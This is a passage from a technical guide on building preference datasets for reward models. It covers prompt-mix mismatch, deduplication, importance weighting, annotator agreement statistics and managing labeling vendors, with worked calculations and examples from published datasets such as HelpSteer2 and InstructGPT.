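Seegmiller and Preum investigated this in their LENS study, published in April 2026. They divided WildChat's English prompts by time, type of user and place, which gave them 192 combinations of training and test prompts. They grouped users by date of first appearance in the data and number of prompts sent per day. The places were nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

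They fine-tuned three open base models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each set contained prompts from one period, group or place. Each model then answered prompts from a different period, group or place, and its answers were compared with those of the same base model trained on prompts from that source. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answer was better.

| What differed between training and test | Average MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tied |
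|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The mismatched models did worse in all three cases, but MAUVE did not predict well how much worse. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different times, yet models mismatched by user group lost twice as often. This is partly because the opponent in the time comparisons trained on every month up to the test, including the earlier months, while the two models in the other comparisons trained on data from entirely different people or places.

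It is still surprising that a model would win only 1% or 2% of the time because its training prompts came from other English-speaking users. Most requests for an email or an essay should not depend that much on who sent them. The opponent may have won so often because it was trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but noticed that heavy users often sent variations on one template, which could end up in both training and test data. They also gave no random baseline, which would have shown how often a model loses when both training sets come from the same mix.

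Part of the apparent difference between places may also be a difference in language, because the study's language filter let some non-English prompts through. One of the "English" prompts from Paris that the study gives as an example is in French.

LENS tested supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to copy example answers, rather than training on preference data. A reward model only has to rank answers and might handle unfamiliar prompts better or worse. OpenAI's models wrote the example answers, and an AI judge may have favored answers closer to them in style. The prompts date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the loss rates may not apply to current large models. The results give developers a good reason to test on their own users' prompts, but they can't be used to predict how much a given mismatch will reduce performance.

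### De-duplication and difficulty filters

The easiest correction is to limit repeats. Arena began to cap its most common 0.1% of prompts at about 25 occurrences each, according to *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) by LMSYS, the group that launched the site. That affected around 1,000 prompts, mostly greetings. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes a stricter rule from July 2025 that limits the number of copies kept of any prompt in the top 0.5% by frequency.

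The newer rule finds repeats with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text. Identical prompts get identical codes, so the check is fast even on millions of prompts. But changing one word changes the code, so paraphrases go undetected unless the developer also compares embeddings.

Capping the number of copies of each prompt is better than keeping only one. Two visitors may type the same question but see answers from different models, in which case the second vote adds new information. For this reason, it could be worth keeping five copies of a good medical question, though not five hundred copies of "hi".

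Some developers also remove easy prompts, as Hu and colleagues did, but that can skew the mix of prompts from a crowd. Chiang and colleagues used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with a weaker open model, Llama 2 70B, on 30 prompts from each of several Arena topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. A filter that kept only prompts with a clear winner would favor the programming prompts. If the target mix includes movie recommendations, the developer should filter within each topic to keep the harder movie requests.

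### Quotas and importance weights

Neither of these steps will bring the data to a chosen mix. For that, a developer can discard pairs until the shares match the target, or keep all the pairs and give some more influence than others. These *importance weights* are simple to calculate:

weight of a group = its share of the target ÷ its share of the data

During training, the developer multiplies the loss on each pair by its group's weight. Suppose the crowd supplied 10,000 pairs in the invented mix above.

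| Group | Pairs | Share of data | Target share | Weight | Pairs × weight | Pairs kept under quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Chat | 7,500 | 75% | 40% | 0.53 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Documents | 500 | 5% | 40% | 8 | 4,000 | 500 |

Quotas discard most of the data. The 500 document pairs must make up 40% of the total, so the developer can keep only 1,250 pairs. Weighting keeps all 10,000, and the weighted totals match the target exactly.

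But 10,000 weighted pairs tell the developer less than 10,000 pairs collected in the right proportions. A standard estimate of how much less is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights of all the pairs add up to 10,000, and their squares add up to about 36,133 (2,000 for code, about 2,133 for chat and 32,000 for documents). Dividing 10,000² by 36,133 gives an effective sample size of about 2,770. An average over that many equally weighted pairs would be about as precise, assuming that the pairs are independent and equally noisy. The figure is a useful warning, but the true loss may be smaller because a reward model can apply what it learns from chat to documents.

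Nearly all the loss in effective sample size comes from the 500 document pairs. Each counts 15 times as much as a chat pair, and so does any mistake in its label. After reweighting, another 10,000 chat pairs would raise the effective sample size only to about 2,860, while another 1,000 document pairs would raise it to about 6,760. A developer with money for more labels should therefore spend it on the group with the large weight. If it cannot get more of those labels, it could cap the weight below 8, which would reduce the influence of a few hundred labels but leave the mix somewhat off target.

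Arena uses similar weights when it ranks models. Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair of models, so that frequent match-ups would not dominate. The site sets those probabilities, but nobody knows the probability that a visitor will ask a particular question, so weights for the prompt mix depend on estimated shares. Reweighting also requires data on the traits being adjusted. compar:IA collects nothing on visitors' ages, jobs or education, so a developer can reweight its data by topic or language but cannot make its visitors match the French population on those traits.

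### Prompts nobody wrote

As with the coding prompts missing from HelpSteer2, reweighting could not help if the crowd had supplied no document pairs, because the weight would be 40% divided by zero.

The same problem is harder to notice inside a group that does have some data. Suppose the 500 document pairs came from a site with Arena's 12,000-character limit, while the developer's customers upload forty-page reports. With a weight of 8, documents make up the planned 40% of the training data, so the category counts match the target even though every document is short. The reward model has learned more about judging summaries of two-page letters, but it has no direct evidence about how to judge an answer that overlooks a clause on page 31.

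Comparing prompt lengths within the group or reading a few dozen prompts from each side would reveal this gap. To close it, the developer needs new prompts from people who work with long documents. It could ask customers for permission to use theirs, or pay a vendor to find suitable documents and write realistic questions about them. Annotators would then need to judge new answers to those prompts, since the crowd voted on answers about other documents.

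## Measuring label quality with agreement, known answers and repeat judgments

Most preference judgments have no answer key, so developers measure their quality indirectly. They check whether annotators agree with each other, get obvious cases right, and make the same choice when shown the same comparison again.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. It is easy to misread, because two people who never looked at the answers would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

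κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of pairs, and each chooses answer A 70% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both choose B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

An agreement rate of 80% gives a kappa of 0.60 if both annotators choose A half the time, but −0.11 if both choose it 90% of the time. If the interface shows the answers in random order, A should win about half the time. If A wins much more often, annotators may be favoring its position on the screen.

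Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the judgments are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how well chatbots use what they know about a user's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. The annotators had almost no bad items to find, so the check could not show whether they would have noticed one. The low kappa therefore doesn't mean they were careless.

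Agreement on real preferences is often modest, even among experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair of reports agreed 71.4% of the time. The average kappa between two experts was 0.412, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.428. Both values are moderate by a common convention, which uses that label for values between 0.41 and 0.60.

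Agreement also varied by topic, from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts. A dataset with more arts prompts would therefore have a lower kappa even if its annotators were equally careful. A developer comparing two vendors, or comparing a vendor with crowd workers, should give both groups the same prompts or compare them within each topic.

### Graded scales and partial overlap

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the square of the distance:

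penalty = (distance between the ratings)² ÷ (largest possible distance)²

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

On a five-point scale, quadratically weighted kappa gives ratings one point apart a penalty of 1/16 and ratings four points apart a penalty of 1. Suppose two annotators each use all five points equally often, match on half the items and differ by one point on the rest. Chance agreement is 20%, so ordinary kappa is 0.375. The average penalty is 1/32, compared with 1/4 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.875.

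Weighted kappa is less suitable for preferences because it can penalize two disagreements equally when only one gives a reward model contradictory labels. "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are two steps apart, as are "A much better" and a tie, but only the first pair favors opposite answers. A developer that plans to keep only "chosen" and "rejected" should therefore also count how often annotators choose opposite answers.

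Cohen's kappa needs two annotators who judged the same items, and Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of judgments on every item. Large projects often have neither, because people work on different batches and some leave partway through. Krippendorff's alpha works with whatever judgments exist on each item, as long as enough items have at least two:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

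The developer can define disagreement to suit categories, ranked scales or numbers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses the version for ranked scales, because its annotators rated the similarity of AI answers on a five-point scale and did not all rate the same pairs.

The study also reports that two annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people picking points at random would be that close 52% of the time.

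### Items with known answers

Comparing two annotators may not reveal much if both click without reading. Developers therefore mix in items with an obvious correct answer. For example, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included pairs of identical responses, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, included a question with a verifiable answer.

In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 5% of the pairs in a dataset of AI-generated videos as hidden checks and discarded the work of any annotator who failed them. An annotator who judged 200 pairs would see about ten checks. A careful person who gets each check right 98% of the time would still miss at least one in about 18% of such batches. Allowing an occasional slip, or finding out what went wrong, is therefore better than immediately discarding someone's work.

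Developers also use known answers to choose annotators. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, required applicants to get at least nine of ten easy pairs right. Someone guessing between two answers would pass about 1% of the time. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) required 16 correct out of 20 for an image dataset. A guesser would pass about 0.6% of the time, but someone who is right on 80% of such pairs would pass only about 63% of the time.

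The correct answers in the image test came from 20 professional artists, who did not always agree with each other. The test therefore selected annotators for sharing the artists' taste as well as for paying attention. A developer of an image model may want this, but such annotators may not represent the model's users.

Easy checks are good at catching people who click at random but much less useful for finding subtle biases. An annotator could pass every check and still pick the longer answer whenever the choice is close.

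### Asking the same person twice

Two annotators may disagree because they want different things, or because each of them is inconsistent. Repeat judgments measure the inconsistency directly.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair came from a model with access to personal details about them, and the other was written without that access. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

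| Original preference | Pairs | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

For this reason, the study tested its reward models only on strong preferences. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some who changed their judgment may have moved to a tie instead of switching sides. Questions about one's own life may also produce less stable choices than questions about code, for example.

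An annotator who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice twice on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Two annotators with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would also agree on only 68% of pairs, so agreement of around 70% doesn't show that annotators have different tastes.

A repeat test should reverse the order of the answers, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* did. Otherwise someone who always picks the answer on the left will look consistent. Every repeated similarity rating in that study was within one point of the original, but being within one point is a looser standard than preferring the same answer again, and similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference.

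### What extra labels buy

A developer can reduce random errors by having several people judge each pair and taking the majority. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent. With three annotators, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If each person independently has a 70% chance of labeling a pair correctly, the majority of three labels is right 78.4% of the time, and the majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. The first two extra labels add 8.4 percentage points, and the next two add 5.3. On pairs where people are right less than half the time, adding labels makes the majority less accurate. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

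Errors are often not independent. Annotators may all believe the same confident falsehood or follow the same bad instruction. Suppose every annotator gets the same fifth of the pairs wrong and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Annotators per pair | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if all are fooled on a fifth of pairs |
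|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |

In the last column, the majority can be right at most 80% of the time, however many annotators the developer hires. The shared mistakes also make the annotators look more reliable without making any of them more accurate. Any two agree on 82.5% of pairs, compared with 58% when their errors are independent.

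High agreement between AI annotators does not necessarily mean their labels are accurate. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 comparisons, while language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The higher agreement may reflect more careful labeling, but it may also reflect shared biases from similar training data.

Working conditions could also lead annotators to make the same mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in annotators' state during the work systematically distort their labels. For example, if a whole team is tired by the end of a shift, they may all start to prefer the answer that is quicker to read. Spreading each pair's judgments across different times and teams would help more than adding another annotator from the same shift.

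The majority calculation also shows that a reward model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate between annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. But if each expert were independently right 82.7% of the time, two experts would agree on 71.4% of pairs, and a perfect model would match 82.7% of single labels and 92% of three-person majorities. The true limit will be lower if the experts want different things, but a model that predicts the choice most experts make can still match individual experts more often than they match each other.

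Averages can be reliable even when single labels are not. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its labels into random halves and used each half to estimate people's preferences about where advertisements are placed. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of 0.966 without advertising labels on the answers and 0.975 with them. This supports using the averages to compare placements, although any bias shared by all the annotators would appear in both halves.

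### Agreement after filtering

High agreement in a finished dataset may only reflect how the developer filtered it. Even if five people choose at random between two answers, at least three of them must pick the same one. A rule that keeps a pair when at least three of the five agree therefore removes nothing.

Stricter rules can be even more misleading. Three people choosing at random will all agree on a quarter of the pairs. If the developer keeps only those pairs, the dataset has perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, even though every label is random. The only warning sign is that the developer had to discard three quarters of the data.

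Requiring three of five annotators to agree can filter out some comparisons when they can also call a tie. Cheng and colleagues used this rule when experts compared their finished video model with others. But five people choosing at random among win, lose and tie would still reach a majority about 63% of the time.

For *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) removed 15% of their samples because three annotators could not agree on a preference. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 but do not state whether they calculated it before or after the removal. If they calculated it after, it measures agreement only on the remaining samples, and agreement on the full set was lower.

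Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgments on each image pair and trained only on pairs where confidence in the label exceeded 95%. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it can skew the prompt mix, as a difficulty filter can, because it removes more prompts on subjects where people often disagree.

A better practice is to measure agreement on a random sample before removing disputed pairs, and to publish the share removed. Cheng and colleagues calculated a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. Their five professional annotators had first practiced on batches of 200 and discussed conflicts until agreement stabilized. The kappa therefore shows that these annotators could learn to apply one standard, but ordinary viewers may not share it.

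### Error or difference of opinion

Researchers disagree about whether disputed labels are mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats them largely as noise that a reward model should not learn. It puts the noise in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data at 38.97% and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. But if a prompt has two reasonable readings, two annotators can choose different answers without either being wrong.

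*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating a "ground-truth" label for each pair and a reliability score for each annotator. This could help with careless workers, but with any such method, a careful person with unusual tastes may also look unreliable.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement comes from differences in what people want. They studied HelpSteer2, including pairs that NVIDIA had left out of its release because of high disagreement, and MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four judgments each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

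The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
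| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

For some prompts, it would be hard to call a preference for either answer an error. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. A MultiPref prompt asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long.

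The prompt mix also affects why people disagree. Disputes over safety appeared only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Adding such prompts will probably lower agreement, even if the annotators are just as good.

The categories in the table are less certain than they may look. Three of the researchers independently coded another 50 pairs from each dataset, and their kappa was only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which they used to give partial credit for overlapping lists of causes, was 0.68 and 0.62. The researchers were also inferring the annotators' reasons. Many pairs differ in length, including ones that annotators agree on, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the dispute. Repeat judgments would help settle this, because people with a real difference in taste should still disagree when they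 judge the pair again.

Still, the study gives developers a good reason to keep more than the majority label. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two answers in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in a pair with high agreement. They also trained models to predict how much people's opinions of an answer would vary. On MultiPref, these models identified strongly disputed pairs better than a standard model trained on majority labels (0.615 against 0.458, where guessing scores 0.5), and were just as accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. An AI judge was no better at recognizing disputes, and picked a winner about as often on disputed MultiPref pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

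Chua, Lee and colleagues argue in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) that forcing people to choose one answer hides others they would accept. They had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people per prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support. For instance, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

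The example is convincing, but the 79% figure is weak evidence. Participants accepted about 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that their judgments reflected different points of view.

A third possibility is that people often answer questions on which they have no stable opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from decades of survey research. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some close verdicts would also flip after removing the same number of people at random, so inconsistency itself probably has a smaller effect than this figure suggests.

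These explanations call for different remedies. A developer can drop labels that people give at random, keep both sides of a real difference in taste, and rewrite unclear prompts. Repeat judgments help separate unstable choices from stable ones, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such judgments cannot reveal that people understand the question differently. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, and they would probably keep disagreeing until someone gave them clearer instructions.

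## Managing a vendor from instructions to accepted data

A developer that hires a vendor can write clearer instructions, influence which annotators apply them, and reject labels that don't follow them. The process usually starts with a contract and written instructions, followed by annotator screening, a trial batch and corrections. The vendor then delivers data weekly, and the developer accepts or rejects each delivery.

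### The contract and the schedule

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks finding out where the instructions are unclear, and the buyer should expect to throw out more of the early data than of the later data. In his lecture, Lambert puts the loss at "much of the first batches". By week four or five, the buyer hopes to see its model improve from the data.

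If the six deliveries were equal in size and the buyer discarded the first two, it would lose about $167,000 worth of labels, and each remaining label would cost 50% more than the contract price. A budget based on the price per delivered label will therefore be too low.

Vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers. They have limited staff and tend to favor well-known brands and customers with large budgets, so a new buyer may have to wait. Buyers need to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, which makes it hard to postpone a project when the model is late.

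A vendor can correct its annotators only if the buyer tells it quickly what is wrong, so the buyer needs its training code and tests ready before the first delivery. Lambert warns that an inexperienced team can reach the last weeks still paying people to compare answers from a model it has little confidence in. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reach a final model. This is one practitioner's account, and he notes that larger contracts vary a lot.

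### Instructions and screening for InstructGPT

Buyers seldom publish their instructions. OpenAI released those for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy.

The version for the final evaluations defines "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples. A helpful answer should not assume that "football" means American football, for instance. The instructions also explain what to do when these qualities conflict. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually come first, but a labeler should prefer the more helpful answer if it meets three conditions:

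- it is much more helpful than the other answer
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task is not high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be

So a much better holiday itinerary could win despite a small factual slip, but a much better explanation of a drug dose could not.

OpenAI changed the instructions during the project. Labelers first had to say whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

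In the four-part screening, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a writing grade of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

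A screening test won't necessarily raise agreement among labelers. OpenAI's screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening may still have been useful, because OpenAI mainly wanted people who would notice harmful content, and people who notice more may also find more to disagree about.

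Selecting people who agree with the researchers could also produce a team that shares the researchers' tastes. To test how well preferences carried over between labelers, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. All five groups had passed the same screening test, so the comparison could not reveal a taste that the test had selected for. The unscreened labelers also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, which is more reassuring.

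### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2

For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale AI, rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The first HelpSteer used 200 annotators and one annotation per answer. Wang and colleagues raised the minimum to three annotations per answer because early experiments suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training.

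The guidelines described each score. For example, a helpfulness score of 4 meant the answer fully matched the spirit of the request, while a 2 meant it was partly useful but missed the user's overall goal. Annotators also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as incorrect information or a failure to challenge a false premise, and recorded how confident they were about correctness. They rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which helped them keep their scores consistent.

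If the three helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Answers received 3.41 ratings on average, which implies that about one in five received the two extra ratings.

Annotators' agreement was low at first, so NVIDIA worked with Scale AI to clarify the difficult cases. Annotators had not known, for example, whether coherence covered earlier turns in a conversation, or how to score helpfulness when the request was unclear. Every annotation then went through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. Scale AI removed work from annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. When an answer had more than three annotations, NVIDIA kept only the three that agreed most. It then removed about 10% of the samples because their remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points.

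The table shows agreement as quadratic-weighted kappa, with the rise at each stage.

| Quality rated | At first | After changes during collection | Rise | After the final filter | Further rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | +0.241 | 0.791 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | +0.243 | 0.793 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | +0.218 | 0.428 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | +0.123 | 0.427 | +0.011 |
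| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | +0.194 | 0.548 | +0.012 |

### Better work or stricter selection?

The final filter involved no new ratings, so the rise in helpfulness kappa from 0.706 to 0.791 comes entirely from selection. The earlier rise, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to interpret because it reflects the removal of annotators and outlying scores as well as the clearer instructions.

Suppose three people score an answer 4, 3 and 0 for helpfulness. The gap is more than 2 points, so two more people rate it and give it 4 and 1. Keeping the three closest scores leaves 4, 4 and 3. The average squared difference between pairs of scores falls from 6.6 to 0.7, although nobody has done better work. The mean score rises from 2.4 to 3.7. If the two low scorers had noticed a false claim that the others missed, keeping the closest three would have discarded the best judgments.

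The final filter selected only on helpfulness. It raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which is closely related, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. During collection, kappa rose by 0.194 for verbosity and 0.218 for coherence. Selecting on helpfulness alone would probably not have produced those gains, so the clearer instructions or the removal of careless annotators must have helped too. The published figures do not show which helped more.

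A buyer could test whether new instructions improve the work by setting aside a few hundred answers that it never filters. One random group of annotators would rate them under the old instructions and another under the new ones, and the buyer would calculate each group's kappa from every score. A higher kappa under the new instructions would show that they had helped.

Selection also removed about half of all the annotations. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 rated answers with three annotations each, or about 64,000 annotations in total, so annotators must have produced roughly 128,000. Keeping three annotations out of an average of 3.41 and then removing 10% of the samples would exclude only about 21%. Most of the other exclusions presumably came from failed reviews and distrusted annotators.

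### Accepting or rejecting a delivery

Before the first batch arrives, a contract should settle who pays for losses like these and define a faulty label in terms both sides can apply. The buyer and vendor can agree that an annotator overlooked a response in the wrong language or gave a reason that contradicts the choice, but they will find it much harder to agree that an annotator judged poems badly.

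*HelpSteer3-Preference* required annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. A reviewer can check these reasons against the answers. For example, if an annotator prefers an answer "because it includes the refund deadline", the reviewer can look for the deadline.

Suppose a vendor delivers 5,000 comparisons and the contract allows 5% to be faulty. The buyer checks 200 at random and finds that 20, or 10%, are faulty. The 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. The buyer therefore has good grounds to reject the batch. If only 12 had been faulty, the range would be roughly 3% to 9%, and the buyer should check more comparisons before deciding.

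The buyer should also record why labels failed. If most faults come from three annotators, the vendor can replace their work and keep the rest. If many annotators make the same mistake, the instructions are probably the cause, and the same people would repeat it in a replacement batch. Replacements should cover the same kinds of prompt as the rejected labels to keep the prompt mix on target.

### Specialists and two vendors

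More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Most of the general annotators were in the United States, while the code annotators were spread more widely, with 25.3% in the United States, 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt.

The specialist groups also had some instructions of their own. Code annotators assessed whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, and multilingual annotators penalized answers in the wrong language. These rules define a good answer as well as help people recognize one. A reward model trained on the code labels may learn to favor heavily commented code, even for experienced programmers who don't want it.

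Agreement in the finished data was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.857 for the multilingual comparisons and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the other three groups. Wang and colleagues credit the combination of strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. As in HelpSteer2, they kept the three closest labels and removed samples with large remaining disagreements, so these figures don't show how often the specialists agreed before selection.

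Most of Scale AI's labels clearly favored one answer, while Translated's multilingual labels clustered around a tie. Annotators could not choose a tie, but averaging three labels could produce one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgments. The strong preferences on code prompts, which also came from ShareGPT, support this explanation over their other one, that the multilingual prompts were easier.

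However, an older NVIDIA dataset suggests that the prompts did matter. Most labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of comparisons built on HelpSteer2, are also near a tie. Their standard deviation is 1.72, close to the 1.70 for the multilingual comparisons and well below the 2.04 for the general ones. Scale AI supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2's ratings. If it also supplied them for HelpSteer2-Preference, its annotators too favored labels near a tie when they judged general prompts from ShareGPT. The instructions and answering models also changed between the projects, so this evidence is not conclusive.

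A buyer that uses two vendors can avoid this uncertainty by sending both the same few hundred comparisons. If one vendor's annotators still choose "slightly better" much more often, the prompts cannot be the reason.

The difference can affect training even if the developer ignores the strength of each preference. NVIDIA left ties out when it trained its reward models. Translated's labels produced more ties, so multilingual data made up a smaller share of the training data than of the full dataset, where it was 19.9%.

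### Monitoring annotators without an answer key

Reviewing a sample of an annotator's work works poorly when the answers are close in quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares expert review with giving annotators some pairs twice.

Their model assumes that an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. The chance of agreeing with an expert is then

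agreement with an expert = ½ + ½ × η × c

where c is larger when both people have clear preferences for the same answers. If a careful annotator and an expert would each choose answer A 70% of the time, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. An annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert on 58% of such pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. The expert would need to check thousands of pairs to tell these two people apart.

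For repeated pairs, the formula is

agreement with oneself = ½ + ½ × η × (1 − δ)

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator makes a different choice the second time. The table compares the two checks, using a simple estimate of how many pairs a buyer needs to distinguish the two annotators with a 10% risk of error either way.

| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful on 80% | Pairs needed |
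|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, all pairs split 70/30 | 58% | 56.4% | about 6,300 |
| Repeats, if careful people are 95% consistent | 95% | 86% | about 65 |
| Repeats, if careful people are 68% consistent | 68% | 64.4% | about 1,130 |

Real datasets also contain clearer comparisons, which make expert review easier. Liu and colleagues calculated that, even with a perfect statistical test, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined. For an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, and a buyer who could afford so much expert time might as well have the experts do the labeling.

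Repeated pairs are much cheaper, but only if careful people are consistent, which Liu and colleagues consider a natural assumption. The last row of the table uses the 68% from the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. That figure probably includes some careless judgments, but it suggests that buyers should measure consistency on their own task before relying on it.

The model also assumes that careless annotators choose at random. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one. So buyers still need some pairs with known answers, including pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

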